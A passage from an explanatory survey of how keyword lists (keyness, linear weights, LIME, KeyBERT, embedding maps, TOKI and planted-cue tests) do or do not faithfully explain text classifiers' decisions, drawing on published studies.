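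The size of the difference can be measured by the ratio of the two rates, which is 3 for "excellent" and 1.05 for the other word. But a word that occurs only a few times can get a very high ratio by luck. *Measuring Keyness* therefore recommends a cautious estimate of the ratio, based on a confidence interval. With ordinary 95% intervals, "excellent" is at least 1.8 times as frequent in the positive sentences, and the other word at least 1.03 times. Ranking words by these estimates is a much better way to show how closely they are associated with a label.

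### Twelve classifiers for grant reviews

Okasa, de León and colleagues (2024), in *A Supervised Machine Learning Approach for Assessing Grant Peer Review Reports*, applied keyness to 47,522 expert reviews of proposals submitted to the Swiss National Science Foundation. Annotators marked 3,000 sentences for twelve categories, such as criticism of the proposal, discussion of the applicant's track record and suggestions for improvement. The researchers then fine-tuned a separate transformer for each category and ran all twelve on all 1,612,405 sentences in the reviews. For each category, they used chi-squared to compare the sentences that received the label with those that did not, and listed the 25 terms with the highest values.

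They offered these lists as a check of face validity, meaning whether the results look right on inspection. Most of the lists do look right. For example, the terms for negative statements begin with "lack", "however" and "unclear", and those for suggestions begin with "helpful", "better" and "suggest". The check would have caught a serious error, such as one that put "outstanding" first among the negative terms.

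Comparing word frequencies is less good at catching ordinary errors. The weakest of the twelve classifiers looks for sentences that give a reason for praise or criticism. In a test on 500 sentences, annotators found such a reason in only 53% of the sentences it flagged. Yet its keyword list begins with "lack", "due", "including" and "given", which seem reasonable for such sentences.

The lists also show little about how the models differ. The classifiers for "Track Record" and "Applicant" are separate networks, but their lists share 21 of 25 terms, presumably because many sentences receive both labels. By the invariance argument, the lists would overlap just as much if the networks reached those labels in completely different ways. Calculating keyness from the annotators' labels instead of a classifier's predictions should produce much the same list if the classifier is accurate.

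"Unk" ranks first for both "Track Record" and "Applicant" and fifth for positive statements. It is a placeholder that replaced the names of applicants and their partners to keep the reviews anonymous. Reviewers tend to name applicants when they discuss their qualifications, such as their citation records. Each name would be too rare to stand out, but the placeholder merged thousands of names into one very frequent term. It probably ranks high for positive statements because reviewers often praise the people they name.

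Okasa and colleagues call the placeholder "unk" the most predictive term for the two categories about applicants. Its presence in a sentence does help a reader guess the label, but the classifiers may not use it. They could have learned to, because it also appears in the annotated sentences. It would be a sensible cue for "Applicant", since it usually stands for an applicant, but a classifier that relied on it to detect positive statements might mislabel a neutral sentence that names someone. The classifiers may equally well have ignored the placeholder and responded to "expertise" and "excellent" in the same sentences. The counts are compatible with both possibilities, and distinguishing them would require replacing the placeholder and running the classifiers again.

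### The weights of a linear classifier

With a linear classifier, researchers can read the important words from the model's weights instead of inferring them from frequencies. *Providing More Efficient Access To Government Records* (Baron, Sayed and Oard, 2021) compared such weights with an expert's expectations. Under the US Freedom of Information Act, agencies may withhold passages that reveal internal deliberation before a decision. The study trained classifiers to find such passages in records from the Clinton White House, using paragraphs annotated by an attorney with expertise in this law.

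Before annotating anything, the attorney chose twelve search terms: "option", "recommendation", "proposal", "suggest", "suggestion", "discuss", "discussion", "upcoming", "alternative", "frank", "candid" and "ongoing". Several match words in the courts' description of the exemption, which covers recommendations, proposals and suggestions and is meant to encourage frank communication. The researchers then trained a logistic regression, a linear classifier that turns its score into a probability. The 20 words with the largest positive weights included "counter", "doj" (the Department of Justice), "splitting", "accreditation" and "vouchers", but only one of the attorney's terms, "option".

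The attorney's terms are highly plausible as reasons for withholding a paragraph, but they don't describe the classifier or the attorney's own decisions well. In the files of one official, Elena Kagan, a search for any of the twelve terms found only 32% of the paragraphs that the attorney had marked as exempt. The search had an F1 score, which combines the share of exempt paragraphs found with the share of flagged paragraphs that are exempt, of 40%, compared with 70% for the logistic regression and 49% for flagging every paragraph.

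The weights look odder but are more informative about the model. "Vouchers" is listed among the positive weights and "radiation" among the negative ones, and Kagan's files included folders on school vouchers and radiation experiments. So the classifier had partly learned which subjects in her files involved deliberation. That may be one reason its F1 fell to 53% on the files of another official, Cynthia Rice.

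Weights are direct evidence because the classifier calculates its score from them. Keyness has no such connection to the score. The invented shop's rule can be written as a linear classifier:

score = b + r − 0.5

where b and r are 1 if the review contains "but" and "returned" respectively and 0 otherwise, and a score above zero means "negative". The weight of "died" is zero. But "died" is so much more common in the negative reviews that its chi-squared value is about 97, far above any usual threshold for significance. The opposite can happen too: a word with a large weight may have low keyness because it is rare.

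Even weights need careful reading. The list Baron and colleagues give comes from one of five training rounds, and a large weight affects predictions only for paragraphs that contain the word. If two words nearly always occur together, training can divide the weight between them in different ways with almost no effect on the predictions. This model does use these weights, but they may be a poor guide to what makes a passage deliberative.

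### Class keywords from LIME scores

For a transformer, analysts can instead combine attribution scores from many documents into a list of keywords for each class. *Explaining Classes through Word Attribution* (2021) does this with scores from 100 trained models. *Class Explanations* (Saynova, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2023) uses LIME to study a transformer that assigns speeches in the Swedish parliament to the Moderates or the Social Democrats. After the researchers removed most references to parties and politicians, the transformer classified about 78% of speeches correctly. Two people who tried the task on 100 speeches scored 58% and 56%.

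The method has four steps:

1. Run LIME on each speech, here 2,000 of them, and keep the ten highest-scoring words.
2. Collect the words that favoured one party in one list and the words that favoured the other in a second list.
3. Drop words that occur in only one or two speeches, then sort the rest so that political terms end up at one end and common words at the other.
4. Show the top words together with the text around them.

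Saynova and colleagues tried two ways of sorting the words. The first adds up a word's LIME scores and divides the sum by the number of times the word occurs in the 2,000 speeches. For the Moderates, this puts "left-wing government", "poverty alleviation" and "benefits dependency" near the top, and the Swedish words for "as" and "a" at the bottom. The second uses embeddings from a separate model and ranks words by their position along the direction in which the embeddings vary most. This puts "expenditure area" and "budget bill" first.

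Content words are separated from words such as "also" because a classifier can exploit small differences in how often each party uses the latter. Such differences may be real, but they mean little to a political scientist. Content words are easier to interpret and to compare with what experts know about the parties.

These lists are better evidence about the model than keyness is, because LIME runs the classifier on altered texts. However, the sorting makes them weaker evidence. The embedding-based ranking ignores the LIME scores once the words are in the list, so a word's rank shows only how specialised it is. Dividing by the number of occurrences favours rare words, so a word that matters in three speeches can rank above one that has a slight effect in a thousand.

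Saynova and colleagues also checked whether LIME's ten words for each speech lay mostly towards the political or the common end of the embedding scale. In 1,789 of the 2,000 speeches, they lay towards the common end. The classifier was right on 79% of these speeches and on 88% of the other 211, so political terms may be a sign of more reliable predictions. But a reader who sees only the top of the list could easily miss the common words and conclude that the classifier mainly recognises policies.

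Saynova and colleagues criticise SP-LIME, an earlier method that selects a few representative documents with their explanations, for overemphasising words such as "is" and "the". But if the goal is to find out which words the classifier used, those may be the correct answer. The researchers leave a test of faithfulness to future work. Because they also consider face validity too dependent on the individual researcher, their method shows each keyword in context. This helps with "budget bill", for example, which ranks near the top for both parties.

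### What keywords mean to corpus linguists

Corpus linguists have a good case that keywords can describe a class of texts. Rayson and Potts explain that keywords help a researcher understand the "aboutness" of a text or corpus and work best as a starting point for further investigation. In the cancer study by Seale and colleagues, the men's keywords included "catheter", "biopsy" and "incontinence", and the women's included "scared", "supportive" and "husband". From these and many others, the researchers concluded that the men's experience of the disease centred more on particular areas of the body, while the women's was more holistic. Reading two million words to find this pattern would have taken far longer.

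"Husband" helps to distinguish the women's texts, but the word didn't make the writers women, since the groups existed before anyone counted the words. The same calculation provides no more evidence of causes for a classifier than it does for the patients. The classifier's list is easier to mistake for a list of causes because the words in a text do determine its label.

Keyness statistics are meant to find words typical of a set of texts, and linguists evaluate them on how well they do this. Sönning (2023), in *Evaluation of keyness metrics*, compared 32 of them by checking how well they found verbs typical of academic writing, using an established academic word list as the standard. Sönning distinguishes four things that can make a word typical: it is frequent in the target texts, more frequent there than in the reference texts, spread across many target texts, or spread more widely there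 than in the reference texts. All four are properties of the texts, so a statistic could do perfectly on this test and still rank words that don't affect a classifier's predictions above words that do.

Such a description can still help someone auditing a classifier choose which words to test. "Unk" in the list for positive statements is an obvious candidate.

Blanke and Papadopoulou (2025), in *Keywords in Digital Humanities*, argue that a keyword is a tool for interpretation, "not an intrinsic property of a text". Their experiment with 4,321 United Nations documents on security and human rights also shows a limit of a common way of validating keywords. One method, KeyBERT, chose words whose embeddings resembled those of whole documents, such as "reforms" and "recruitment". Another chose the words that received the most attention in a trained neural network, such as "veterans" and "birmingham".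 The researchers then used the top 500 words from each method to train a decision tree, a simple classifier that applies a series of yes-or-no tests. With either set, the tree misclassified only about ten documents in the whole collection, which included its training documents. KeyBERT chose its keywords without using any classifier of these documents, yet they were enough to predict the labels almost perfectly. Therefore, when a simple model reproduces a classifier's labels from a list of keywords, this shows that the words carry enough information to predict the label, but the original classifier may have relied on other words.

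## Word proximity and embedding analyses

KeyBERT, one of the two methods that Blanke and Papadopoulou tried on the United Nations documents, selects words that are close to a document. "Close" can mean that two words appear near each other in a text, or that they have similar embeddings, even if they never occur in the same text. Neither kind of closeness requires running a classifier to measure, so neither is automatically evidence about a classifier's decisions.

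### Neighbours on the page and neighbours in an embedding

Word proximity within a text is usually measured by co-occurrence, the number of times two words appear within a fixed distance of each other. With a window of four words on either side, "died" in the headphones review co-occurs with "battery" and even with "great", but not with "returned", which comes five words later. Analysts also look for phrases that recur across many documents, such as "waste of money", because a phrase shows how people use a word.

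A keyword can mislead when it is read without the words around it. In *KeySI*, Zhu, Chen and Faust (2026) give the example of a search for sports articles using the words "hockey", "playoffs" and "baseball", which may also return a crime report about vandalism with a baseball bat. Their program therefore also compares embeddings, and discards documents that contain a keyword but don't fit the concept behind it.

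The standard measure of closeness between embeddings is cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Here u · v means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results, and |u| is the length of u, the square root of u · u. The cosine is 1 if two embeddings point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

The two kinds of closeness are connected, because many embeddings come from co-occurrences. Siino, Tinnirello and La Cascia (2024) describe two well-known examples in *The Text Classification Pipeline*. One version of word2vec trains a small network to predict a word from its neighbours, typically within four or five words. GloVe starts from a table of how often words occur together in a large collection of text. Both methods give similar embeddings to words that appear in similar contexts, including words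 with opposite meanings. Lam et al. point out that GloVe gives "expensive" an embedding similar to those of "cheaper" and "inexpensive". This hardly matters when sorting articles by subject, but in a product review "expensive" and "inexpensive" suggest opposite labels.

### KeyBERT and the choice of encoder

KeyBERT needs only a document and an encoder, a model that turns text into embeddings. It works in four steps:

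1. List the words or short phrases in the document as candidates, usually without very common words.
2. Use the encoder to compute one embedding for the whole document and one for each candidate.
3. Calculate the cosine between each candidate and the document.
4. Return the candidates with the highest cosines.

The documentation's example applies this to a short text defining supervised learning. "Learning" and "algorithm" both score about 0.46, and "training" 0.45. When the user also allows two-word phrases, "learning algorithm" comes first with 0.70. These scores measure how well a phrase sums up the text. Unlike SHAP scores, they do not divide up a classifier's output, and a phrase can score far higher than either of its words.

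The first step can remove a classifier's cues before the ranking begins. "But" is on the usual lists of common words, so KeyBERT would normally leave it out for the headphones review, although it is one of the two words the shop's classifier uses. Zhu and colleagues use KeyBERT and keep only nouns, which would also remove "returned".

A further option makes the list more varied. Grootendorst, in *Keyword Extraction with BERT*, was unhappy that the top phrases for a document were all so similar, and added a rule that picks keywords one at a time by the highest value of

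(1 − λ) × cos(candidate, document) − λ × (highest cosine between the candidate and a keyword already on the list)

where λ sets how much variety the user wants. This makes for a better summary. But with this rule a word can miss the list merely because a near-synonym got there first, even if a classifier relied on both.

*Automatic keyphrase extraction and annotation* (2026) groups KeyBERT with methods based on machine learning, but the learning took place when someone trained the encoder, usually for a different purpose. Grootendorst chose an encoder that is good at judging whether two sentences have similar meanings. *Letting the Data Speak* (2026) ran KeyBERT with three encoders, all trained for sentence similarity. *Construction of a Battery Research Knowledge Graph using a Global Open Catalog* (2026) chose among four models by which one produced phrases most similar to the keywords supplied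 with 100 articles. That criterion is sensible for describing battery research, but none of these choices involves a classifier that someone wants to explain.

The choice of embedding can change the keywords considerably. *Explainable Graph Spectral Clustering For GloVe-like Text Embeddings* (2025) describes each cluster of tweets by the 50 words closest to its centre. Most of the words for a cluster of tweets with the hashtag #puredoctrinesofchrist made sense, but the top ones for the same cluster were "names", "security" and "destroyed" with one embedding and "names", "worked" and "cause" with another.

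Analysts can also steer KeyBERT towards a class. *An Improved Method for Class-specific Keyword Extraction* uses a few seed words that describe an economic sector to extract related keywords from entries in the German business registry. These keywords are specific to a class only because a person chose the seed words.

If KeyBERT's embeddings come from a separate encoder, its keywords describe only the text and cannot explain the classifier's decisions. Using the classifier's own embeddings would connect the keywords to the right model, but it still would not show that they explain its decisions.

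### Why the most similar word can matter least

Suppose another shop has a classifier that represents each word by two numbers. It adds up the word vectors of a review to get a document vector, multiplies the first number by 1 and the second by −1, and adds the results. A score above zero means "negative". The review is "Great headphones, returned", with these vectors:

- headphones: (1, 0.5)
- returned: (1, −1)
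- great: (0, 1.5)

They add up to (2, 1), so the score is 2 − 1 = 1 and the label is "negative". Because the score is a sum, we can calculate each word's exact contribution. "Returned" contributes 1 × 1 + (−1) × (−1) = 2.

| Word | Cosine with the document | Contribution to the score | Score without the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| headphones | 1.00 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| great | 0.45 | −1.5 | 2.5 |
| returned | 0.32 | 2 | −1 |

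Ranking the words by similarity puts "headphones" first because its embedding points in exactly the same direction as the document's. But "headphones" contributes least to the decision, and the classifier would still label the review negative without it. "Great" ranks second, although it counts against the label. The only word whose removal changes the label is "returned", which ranks last.

These are the classifier's own embeddings, so the cause is not a poor choice of encoder. The cosine compares a word with the document, while the contribution compares it with the classifier's weights, which the cosine does not use. If the shop changed those weights from (1, −1) to (−1, 1), the label would become "positive" but every cosine would stay the same.

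The two rankings can agree. If a classifier sorts articles by subject, an article's main theme is usually also the reason for its label, so words close to the document will often be words that the classifier uses. Sentiment is different because a review is mostly about the product, which is weak evidence of whether the customer liked it. The analyst can find out whether the rankings agree only by checking the classifier.

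### Comparing phrases with the label

In this example, comparing the words with the classifier's weights seems to work better than comparing them with the document. The cosines between the three words and the weights (1, −1) are 0.32 for "headphones", 1.00 for "returned" and −0.71 for "great". This ranks "returned" first and gives "great" the correct sign. For a linear classifier, then, a word's closeness to the class can be informative even when its closeness to the document is not.

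CAKE, a method for transformers, compares phrases with labels. In *Text classification is keyphrase explainable!*, Akrivousis, Mylonas and colleagues (2023) use keyphrase extraction to explain individual decisions. They argue that keyphrases give shorter explanations than scores for every word and capture some interactions between words, since a phrase usually contains several. For example, "not good" could appear as one unit, whereas SHAP divides its effect between the two words. But this helps only when the interacting words are close together. In the headphones review, "but" and "returned" are eight words apart, so no ordinary keyphrase would contain both.

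*CAKE Transformer Interpretability* describes code that loads the trained classifier, computes embeddings for the keyphrases and labels, and finds the phrases in the text, as exact matches or within a window of a chosen width. The user can keep or drop phrases with negative similarity to the label. Because CAKE loads the trained classifier, it is closer to that classifier than KeyBERT with a separate encoder is. Akrivousis and colleagues say that relying on similarity makes CAKE faster. They compared it with LIME, integrated gradients and attention-based methods on datasets that include film reviews and hate speech.

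The keyword ranking depends heavily on what represents the label. One variant of CAKE uses a written description, such as a few sentences on what counts as hate speech. The description gives the label's intended meaning, but the classifier may have learned a shortcut instead. If the description of "negative" had the embedding (1, 0) in the three-word example, the cosines would be 0.89 for "headphones", 0.71 for "returned" and 0 for "great". The least important word, "headphones", would again rank first.

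In a transformer, the embedding of a phrase contains information from the words around it, and later layers can combine it with the rest of the text in complicated ways. We therefore cannot infer from a phrase's high similarity to the label what the classifier would have done without that phrase. CAKE's phrases may well be faithful in many cases, but showing this requires tests that change the input.

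### A map of a trained embedding layer

In an analysis first published in 2022, Siino and colleagues trained a small network to distinguish Twitter users who spread fake news from users who do not. They trained it from scratch, including its word embeddings, so the embeddings came only from the classifier. They plotted all 75,999 word embeddings in three dimensions and saw two separate clusters.

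To interpret the clusters, the researchers used a simple statistical model to select 3,959 frequent words, about half from each group of users, and excluded words that both groups used. The two sets of words fell largely into different clusters. The Spanish word "únete" ("join up") was a keyword for the spreaders, and "bulos" ("hoaxes") was a keyword for the other users. Words with higher keyness also tended to lie farther from the opposite cluster.

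Training can produce such a pattern quite directly. In a network that simply adds up word vectors, as in the example above, each training step changes the vector v of every word in a document to

v + η (y − p) w

where w is the vector of weights, y is 1 if the document belongs to the class and 0 if it does not, p is the probability that the network gave to the class, and η is a small step size. If a word occurs only in documents of the class, y − p is always positive and every step moves the word in the direction of w. A word that occurs only in other documents moves the opposite way. Frequent words get more of these pushes, which may be why keyness and position went together.

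A word that has moved towards w also adds more to the score, so the network can come to use a word that merely accompanied the real cause in the training data. If "refund" appeared only in negative reviews, a network trained on those reviews would probably learn to respond to it.

The map is therefore better evidence about the classifier than a KeyBERT list, but it describes the vocabulary rather than any particular decision. The network of Siino and colleagues applies filters after the embeddings. If each filter keeps only its highest response in a text, a word far out in one cluster may have no effect on a given user's label. The map also leaves out words that both groups used, which makes the clusters look more distinct. Saynova and colleagues found that their classifier for parliamentary speeches relied largely on common words, and a map made this way would omit nearly all of them. Siino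 and colleagues add that the clusters will not separate in every task, because the authors in a class may have no characteristic vocabulary.

*Prediction is not Explanation* (2025) gives another reason to be careful when inferring what information embeddings contain. It examines property inference, in which researchers train a second model to predict a word's features from its embedding. High accuracy did not mean that the embeddings contained the same knowledge as the feature list. The results depended mainly on the method's limits and on the geometric similarity between the embeddings and the feature vectors.

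### TOKI and relatedness to the class

Embeddings can also be used to check keywords from another method. Lam et al. built TOKI, a program that automatically decides whether a classifier made a correct prediction for acceptable reasons. TOKI takes the keywords that LIME extracts and checks whether they are related in meaning to the class.

Comparing words only with the class name would miss many good ones. Lam et al. give the example of "extension", which has little obvious connection with "computer" but a strong one with "file", which is related to computers. TOKI therefore collects the words that LIME ranks highly in correctly classified training documents and groups them by the similarity of their embeddings. It keeps the groups whose average embedding is close enough to that of the class name, so "extension" can be kept along with "file". The threshold for closeness is the one that best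 separates about 32,000 pairs of synonyms from as many random pairs.

For a new prediction, TOKI matches each of LIME's top words to the most similar word in its collection, then adds up the LIME scores of the related and unrelated words separately. The prediction passes if the total for the related words is at least as high as the total for the unrelated words. Because any single embedding may be biased, TOKI takes a vote across six embeddings.

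Lam et al. tested TOKI on 8,086 predictions, which they describe as having ground truths created by humans. People judged these in quite different ways:

| Predictions | Number | How the verdict came about |
|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts and film reviews | 358 | Crowdworkers guessed the label from highlighted words |
| Mental-health posts and hate speech | 5,251 | A formula measured the overlap with words that people had marked |
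| Software issues | 2,232 | Reviewers rated the explanations |
| Six other datasets | 245 | Three annotators judged each prediction |

With LIME, TOKI agreed with these verdicts in 88% to 96% of cases, depending on the dataset. The high figures partly reflect how few predictions were untrustworthy. In the software issues dataset, 98% of predictions were trustworthy, so approving every prediction would have given 98% agreement, compared with TOKI's 96%. The share of untrustworthy predictions that TOKI caught, between 64% and 78%, is more informative. TOKI also accepted at least 94% of the trustworthy predictions in every dataset, while a version that compared words directly with the class name, instead of using groups of related words, accepted between 1% and 40%.

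TOKI predicts human judgements of plausibility fairly well. Lam et al. define a trustworthy prediction as one that is correct and has plausible reasoning. Once LIME has returned its words and scores, TOKI's verdict no longer depends on the classifier. In the headphones example, the largely unfaithful list "died, battery, returned" would probably do better on such a check than the faithful list "but, returned".

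TOKI's accuracy also depended on the attribution method. For the mental-health posts, it was 88% with LIME, 74% with a method that deletes each word in turn, and 54% with gradients. Lam et al. list the faithfulness of explanations as a threat to the validity of their results, which is why they tried all three methods.

Relatedness is also a loose standard for plausibility. Under the definition Lam et al. adopt, opposites such as "hot" and "cold" count as related. A keyword list that included "excellent" as a reason for a negative label might therefore meet this standard, even though readers would find it odd.

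Lam et al. had to rerun a classifier to see whether it relied on particular words. The classifier, a transformer, had correctly labelled an Amazon review negative, and LIME's top words were "back", "the", "anything" and "through". When the researchers deleted some of these words, the label changed to positive, although the complaint that the book was "too slow" remained. Inserting "back", "through" and "anything" into a positive review also reversed its label. These changes are good evidence, obtained without embeddings, that the classifier depended on irrelevant words.

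In the same example, however, the label stayed negative when the researchers replaced ten highlighted words with rough synonyms, such as "end" for "back" and "by" for "through". Lam et al. conclude that a prediction can be robust and still untrustworthy. The classifier may also have been responding to something the substitutes shared with the originals, in which case it would be too specific to say that it relied on the word "back".

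Lam et al. also used TOKI's word collections to attack classifiers, which tests more directly what the collections contain. The attack swaps a word that supports the label for a similar one with a low average LIME score, and a word unrelated to the label for one that favours another class. Replacing "banal" with "insipid" changed a classifier's label for a film review from negative to positive. On Amazon reviews, the attack succeeded 36% of the time, compared with 19% for an established method that chooses synonyms by meaning alone, but it had almost no advantage on two simpler networks. Where the attack did better, the collections evidently contained information about the classifier. This most likely came from the LIME scores, since the other method also used embeddings.

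### Faithful keywords that puzzle people

Even when a classifier is accurate and simple, a faithful keyword list can include many words whose effect doesn't make sense to people. In *Why is “Problems” Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024) trained logistic regressions on Amazon reviews from five product categories, with 200,000 reviews for each, and found many such words among the 200 with the highest weights and the 200 with the lowest. "Problems" counted towards a positive review. In reviews of car products, "fit" counted towards a negative one, because customers seldom mention that a part fits but do complain when it doesn't.

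To find such words automatically, Qu and colleagues used a language model to estimate how likely each word was to express a positive sentiment. Its estimates correlated at 0.91 with participants' intuitions, so the model, like TOKI, was good at predicting what people would find reasonable. But a word such as "problems" could get a low probability of being positive and still have one of the largest positive weights in the classifier. A relatedness test would reject this keyword even though it is faithful and the classifier performs well, with an F1 score of at least 0.90 for every category.

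The main experiment divided 300 participants equally among six versions of a website. Each participant saw four puzzling words, decided whether each pointed to a positive or a negative review, and described situations in which a customer might use it that way. They also said whether the system should treat each word as strong evidence. The correct answer was always yes, because Qu and colleagues had included only words whose removal made the classifier significantly less accurate.

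Without any help, participants chose the right sentiment 50% of the time, no better than guessing. This does not mean that people are generally so bad at interpreting keywords, since the researchers had picked these words for being puzzling. The other versions of the site offered one or two kinds of help:

- A pie chart showed how many training reviews with the word were positive and how many were negative.
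- A list of examples contained 25 positive and 25 negative reviews with the word.
- A list of phrases showed how the word typically occurred in each class.

To find the phrases, a program started from the keyword in each review and added words to the left and right, up to five on each side, until the language model classified the phrase's sentiment with more than 80% confidence. It then selected phrases that were frequent but different from each other. For "problems", the positive phrases included "no more problems" and "without any problems", and the negative ones included "problems since". "Minutes" was positive for car products, which customers could install "in minutes", and negative for pet supplies, which often did not last long.

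Participants who saw only the pie chart made more correct judgements, and made them quickly, but did not find the chart helpful or the system more trustworthy. They were also no better at describing when a customer would use the word. Qu and colleagues warn that numbers alone may persuade people to accept a keyword without understanding it. Examples alone took a long time to read and did not significantly improve judgements of sentiment. Combining the chart with either examples or phrases gave the best results. Only the combination with phrases also led to significantly more valid descriptions than no help at all. Confidence remained moderate in every group.

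The classifier in this study was linear, so its weights show exactly how it used each word. The participants' confusion is therefore not evidence that the keywords were unfaithful to the classifier. They were confused because they did not know why a word had received its weight, which the surrounding phrases explained.

However, that reason concerns the training data, and the classifier does not use the phrases. Qu and colleagues removed common words before training, and the classifier counts the remaining words one at a time, so it gives "problems" the same positive weight in "no more problems" as in "problems with the zipper". A participant who has seen the phrases might reasonably assume that the classifier distinguishes the two, and would then misjudge how it treats the review about the zipper.

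## Experiments in which the cue the classifier uses is known

Unlike Qu and colleagues' linear classifier, a transformer has no word weights that researchers can read directly. They can still test a keyword method on a transformer by planting a single cue in the training data, confirming that the trained classifier depends on it, and checking whether the method ranks that cue first.

### How to plant a cue

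Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, set out this design for text classifiers. It has five steps:

1. Choose a cue, such as a made-up word that always goes with one label.
2. Copy some of the training documents, insert the cue at a random place in each copy and set the label to match it. Add the copies to the original documents.
3. Train one classifier on the enlarged collection and another of the same type on the original documents.
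4. Test both on new documents that all contain the cue.
5. Apply the keyword method to the first classifier and compare the top of its list with the cue.

In the fourth step, the first classifier should be right almost every time and the second should do no better than guessing. The labels of these test documents depend only on the cue, so the first classifier could not predict them correctly from other words.

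Without this check, the experimenter would know what is in the data but not what the classifier learned from it. *XAI-Units* (2025) argues that correct answers derived from synthetic data can be trusted only when combined with handcrafted models. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) similarly criticises tests on tabular data that define the correct answer independently of the model.

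Planted cues come closest to a direct test of faithfulness because the correct answer does not depend on what readers find reasonable or on another attribution method's output. Many evaluations instead rely on human annotation, which can only test plausibility. *Unifying VXAI* (2025) lists 119 works that compare explanations with a supposedly correct answer, and in 69 of them that answer comes from human annotation.

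A simpler way to know which words a classifier uses is to choose a classifier that people can read. Ribeiro and colleagues trained logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten words per review, and LIME recovered more than 90% of those words on average. A method that removed one word at a time did much worse on the decision trees, where changing a single word often has no effect. But success on such simple classifiers is weak evidence that a method works on neural networks, where planted cues are most useful.

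### Which methods rank the cue first

Bastings and colleagues used three kinds of cue, built from special words that did not occur in the original data:

- With a single-word cue, one of two special words decides the label by its presence.
- With a word in context, the same two words decide the label only if a third special word is present too.
- With an ordered pair, both words are present and the one that comes first decides the label.

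The two-word cues imitate shortcuts that occur in practice. Sentiment classifiers trained on film reviews have learned to rely on ratings such as "3 out of 10", in which "3" alone does not indicate the sentiment, and to largely ignore the rest of the review.

The researchers planted these cues in short film reviews, long film reviews and Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. They trained BERT, which is a transformer, and an LSTM, an older network that reads a text word by word and carries forward information from earlier words. Every classifier trained with a cue correctly labelled at least 99.7% of the test documents containing that cue, compared with 50% for those trained without it. Accuracy on ordinary documents hardly changed.

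To score a method, Bastings and colleagues counted how many of the cue's words it put in the top place, or in the top two places for a two-word cue. These are the results for the long film reviews:

| Method | Classifier | Single word | Word in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | BERT | 99% | 87% | 96% |
| Length of the gradient | LSTM | 100% | 50% | 52% |
| Gradient times embedding | BERT | 59% | 35% | 50% |
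| Gradient times embedding | LSTM | 100% | 35% | 81% |
| Integrated gradients | BERT | 99% | 62% | 61% |
| Integrated gradients | LSTM | 100% | 71% | 79% |
| LIME | BERT | 99% | 77% | 71% |
| LIME | LSTM | 100% | 66% | 80% |

Most methods found the cue when it was a single word, but they often made errors when it was two words. The best method also depended on the classifier. The length of the gradient was almost perfect for BERT, but for the LSTM it typically found only one word of a pair. A good result for one type of network therefore doesn't justify using the method on another.

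Settings that a user may never see mattered just as much. A word's gradient is a list of numbers, one for each number in its embedding, and a method has to turn this list into a single score. On the short reviews, using the gradient's length as a vector found BERT's single-word cue 99% of the time, while averaging the numbers, which lets positive and negative values cancel, found it about 42% of the time. Integrated gradients found this cue in 29% of short reviews when it started from the usual baseline of all zeros, and in 71% when it started from BERT's marker for a hidden word. LIME found 44% of the ordered pairs' words in BERT's long reviews when it used 100 altered copies of each review, and 70% when it used 1,000.

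These results come from one training run per classifier, so small differences in the table may not mean much. The large differences are hard to dismiss, and they show up in actual keyword lists. In one film review without a planted cue, "eastwood" scored highest of all words by gradient length, lowest by LIME, and in the middle by integrated gradients. A developer checking whether BERT had linked certain names to a label could have found support for either answer.

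### From made-up words to actors' names

A planted word is unusually easy to find. It has no other meaning, it predicts the label perfectly, and in these experiments it occurred in about a sixth of the training documents. In natural language, a classifier may combine twenty weak cues, some of which matter only next to certain other words, and a method that finds one dominant cue could still fail there. The test also checks only the top one or two keywords, because nobody knows the correct ranking of the rest. Even a list with both words of an ordered pair at the top doesn't show that their order decides the label.

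In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) used a more natural cue. They replaced other actors' names in film reviews with the names of two chosen actors, so that one appeared only in positive reviews and the other only in negative ones. They then trained GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to classify the reviews.

The names affected the classifier even though only about 0.3% of the training reviews contained one. It labelled 84% of positive reviews correctly with their original actors, but only 54% when the "negative" actor replaced them. When the names appeared in 1% of the training reviews, it misclassified every review that contained the wrong actor. An actor who appeared in the expected class only 80% of the time still lowered accuracy by four percentage points, although the name occurred in just 0.1% of the reviews.

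Eshuijs and colleagues then tested whether attribution scores could distinguish a name that mattered from one that didn't. They scored the name in two versions of each of 1,000 positive reviews, one with the "negative" actor and one with a random name. LIME distinguished the two kinds of name better than integrated gradients did. A new method, which traces the influence of individual attention components back to words, did about as well as LIME on one measure and better on another. It needed one run of the classifier per review, compared with 3,000 for LIME.

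The researchers confirmed how the cue passed through the network by switching off the attention components that responded to the names. A misleading name then lowered accuracy by an average of 6 percentage points instead of 30, while accuracy with the original names changed by less than one point. This is strong evidence about the names, but Eshuijs and colleagues warn that their method may not work as well for other cues. For example, if the network gathers information from a whole sentence at its full stop, the method could rank the full stop highest.

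### The newsgroup classifier

LIME's best-known success involved a cue that nobody had planted, header words such as "Posting" in the classifier for posts about atheism and Christianity. When Ribeiro and colleagues tried that classifier on 1,638 web pages about the two subjects, its accuracy fell from 94% to 57.3%, not much better than guessing. They also trained a version without many of the words they did not expect to be useful elsewhere. Its accuracy was lower on the newsgroup posts (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%), so anyone choosing by accuracy on the newsgroup posts would have picked the classifier that did worse on the web pages.

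The web pages show, without relying on LIME, that the classifier depended on features of the newsgroup posts that were of little use elsewhere, as the keywords had suggested. They don't show how much "Posting" contributed on its own.

LIME's lists also helped people without training in machine learning. Crowdworkers who saw the keywords for a few posts were good at telling which of the two classifiers would work better on other texts. In another experiment, workers crossed out words that seemed irrelevant, and the researchers retrained the classifier without them. After three rounds, which took about 11 minutes in total, the classifiers used around 200 fewer words on average and did much better on the web pages, which the workers had never seen.

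This is the strongest case for attribution keywords. It worked partly because the shortcut consisted of words in the text and because "Posting" obviously has nothing to do with atheism.

### Cues that the investigator does not suspect

Ribeiro and colleagues also had some success in an image experiment where participants weren't told the cue. They deliberately trained a classifier to recognise wolves by the snow in the background and showed its predictions to 27 graduate students. Before seeing any explanations, 12 students mentioned snow as a possible cue and 10 trusted the classifier. Afterwards, 25 mentioned snow and 3 trusted it.

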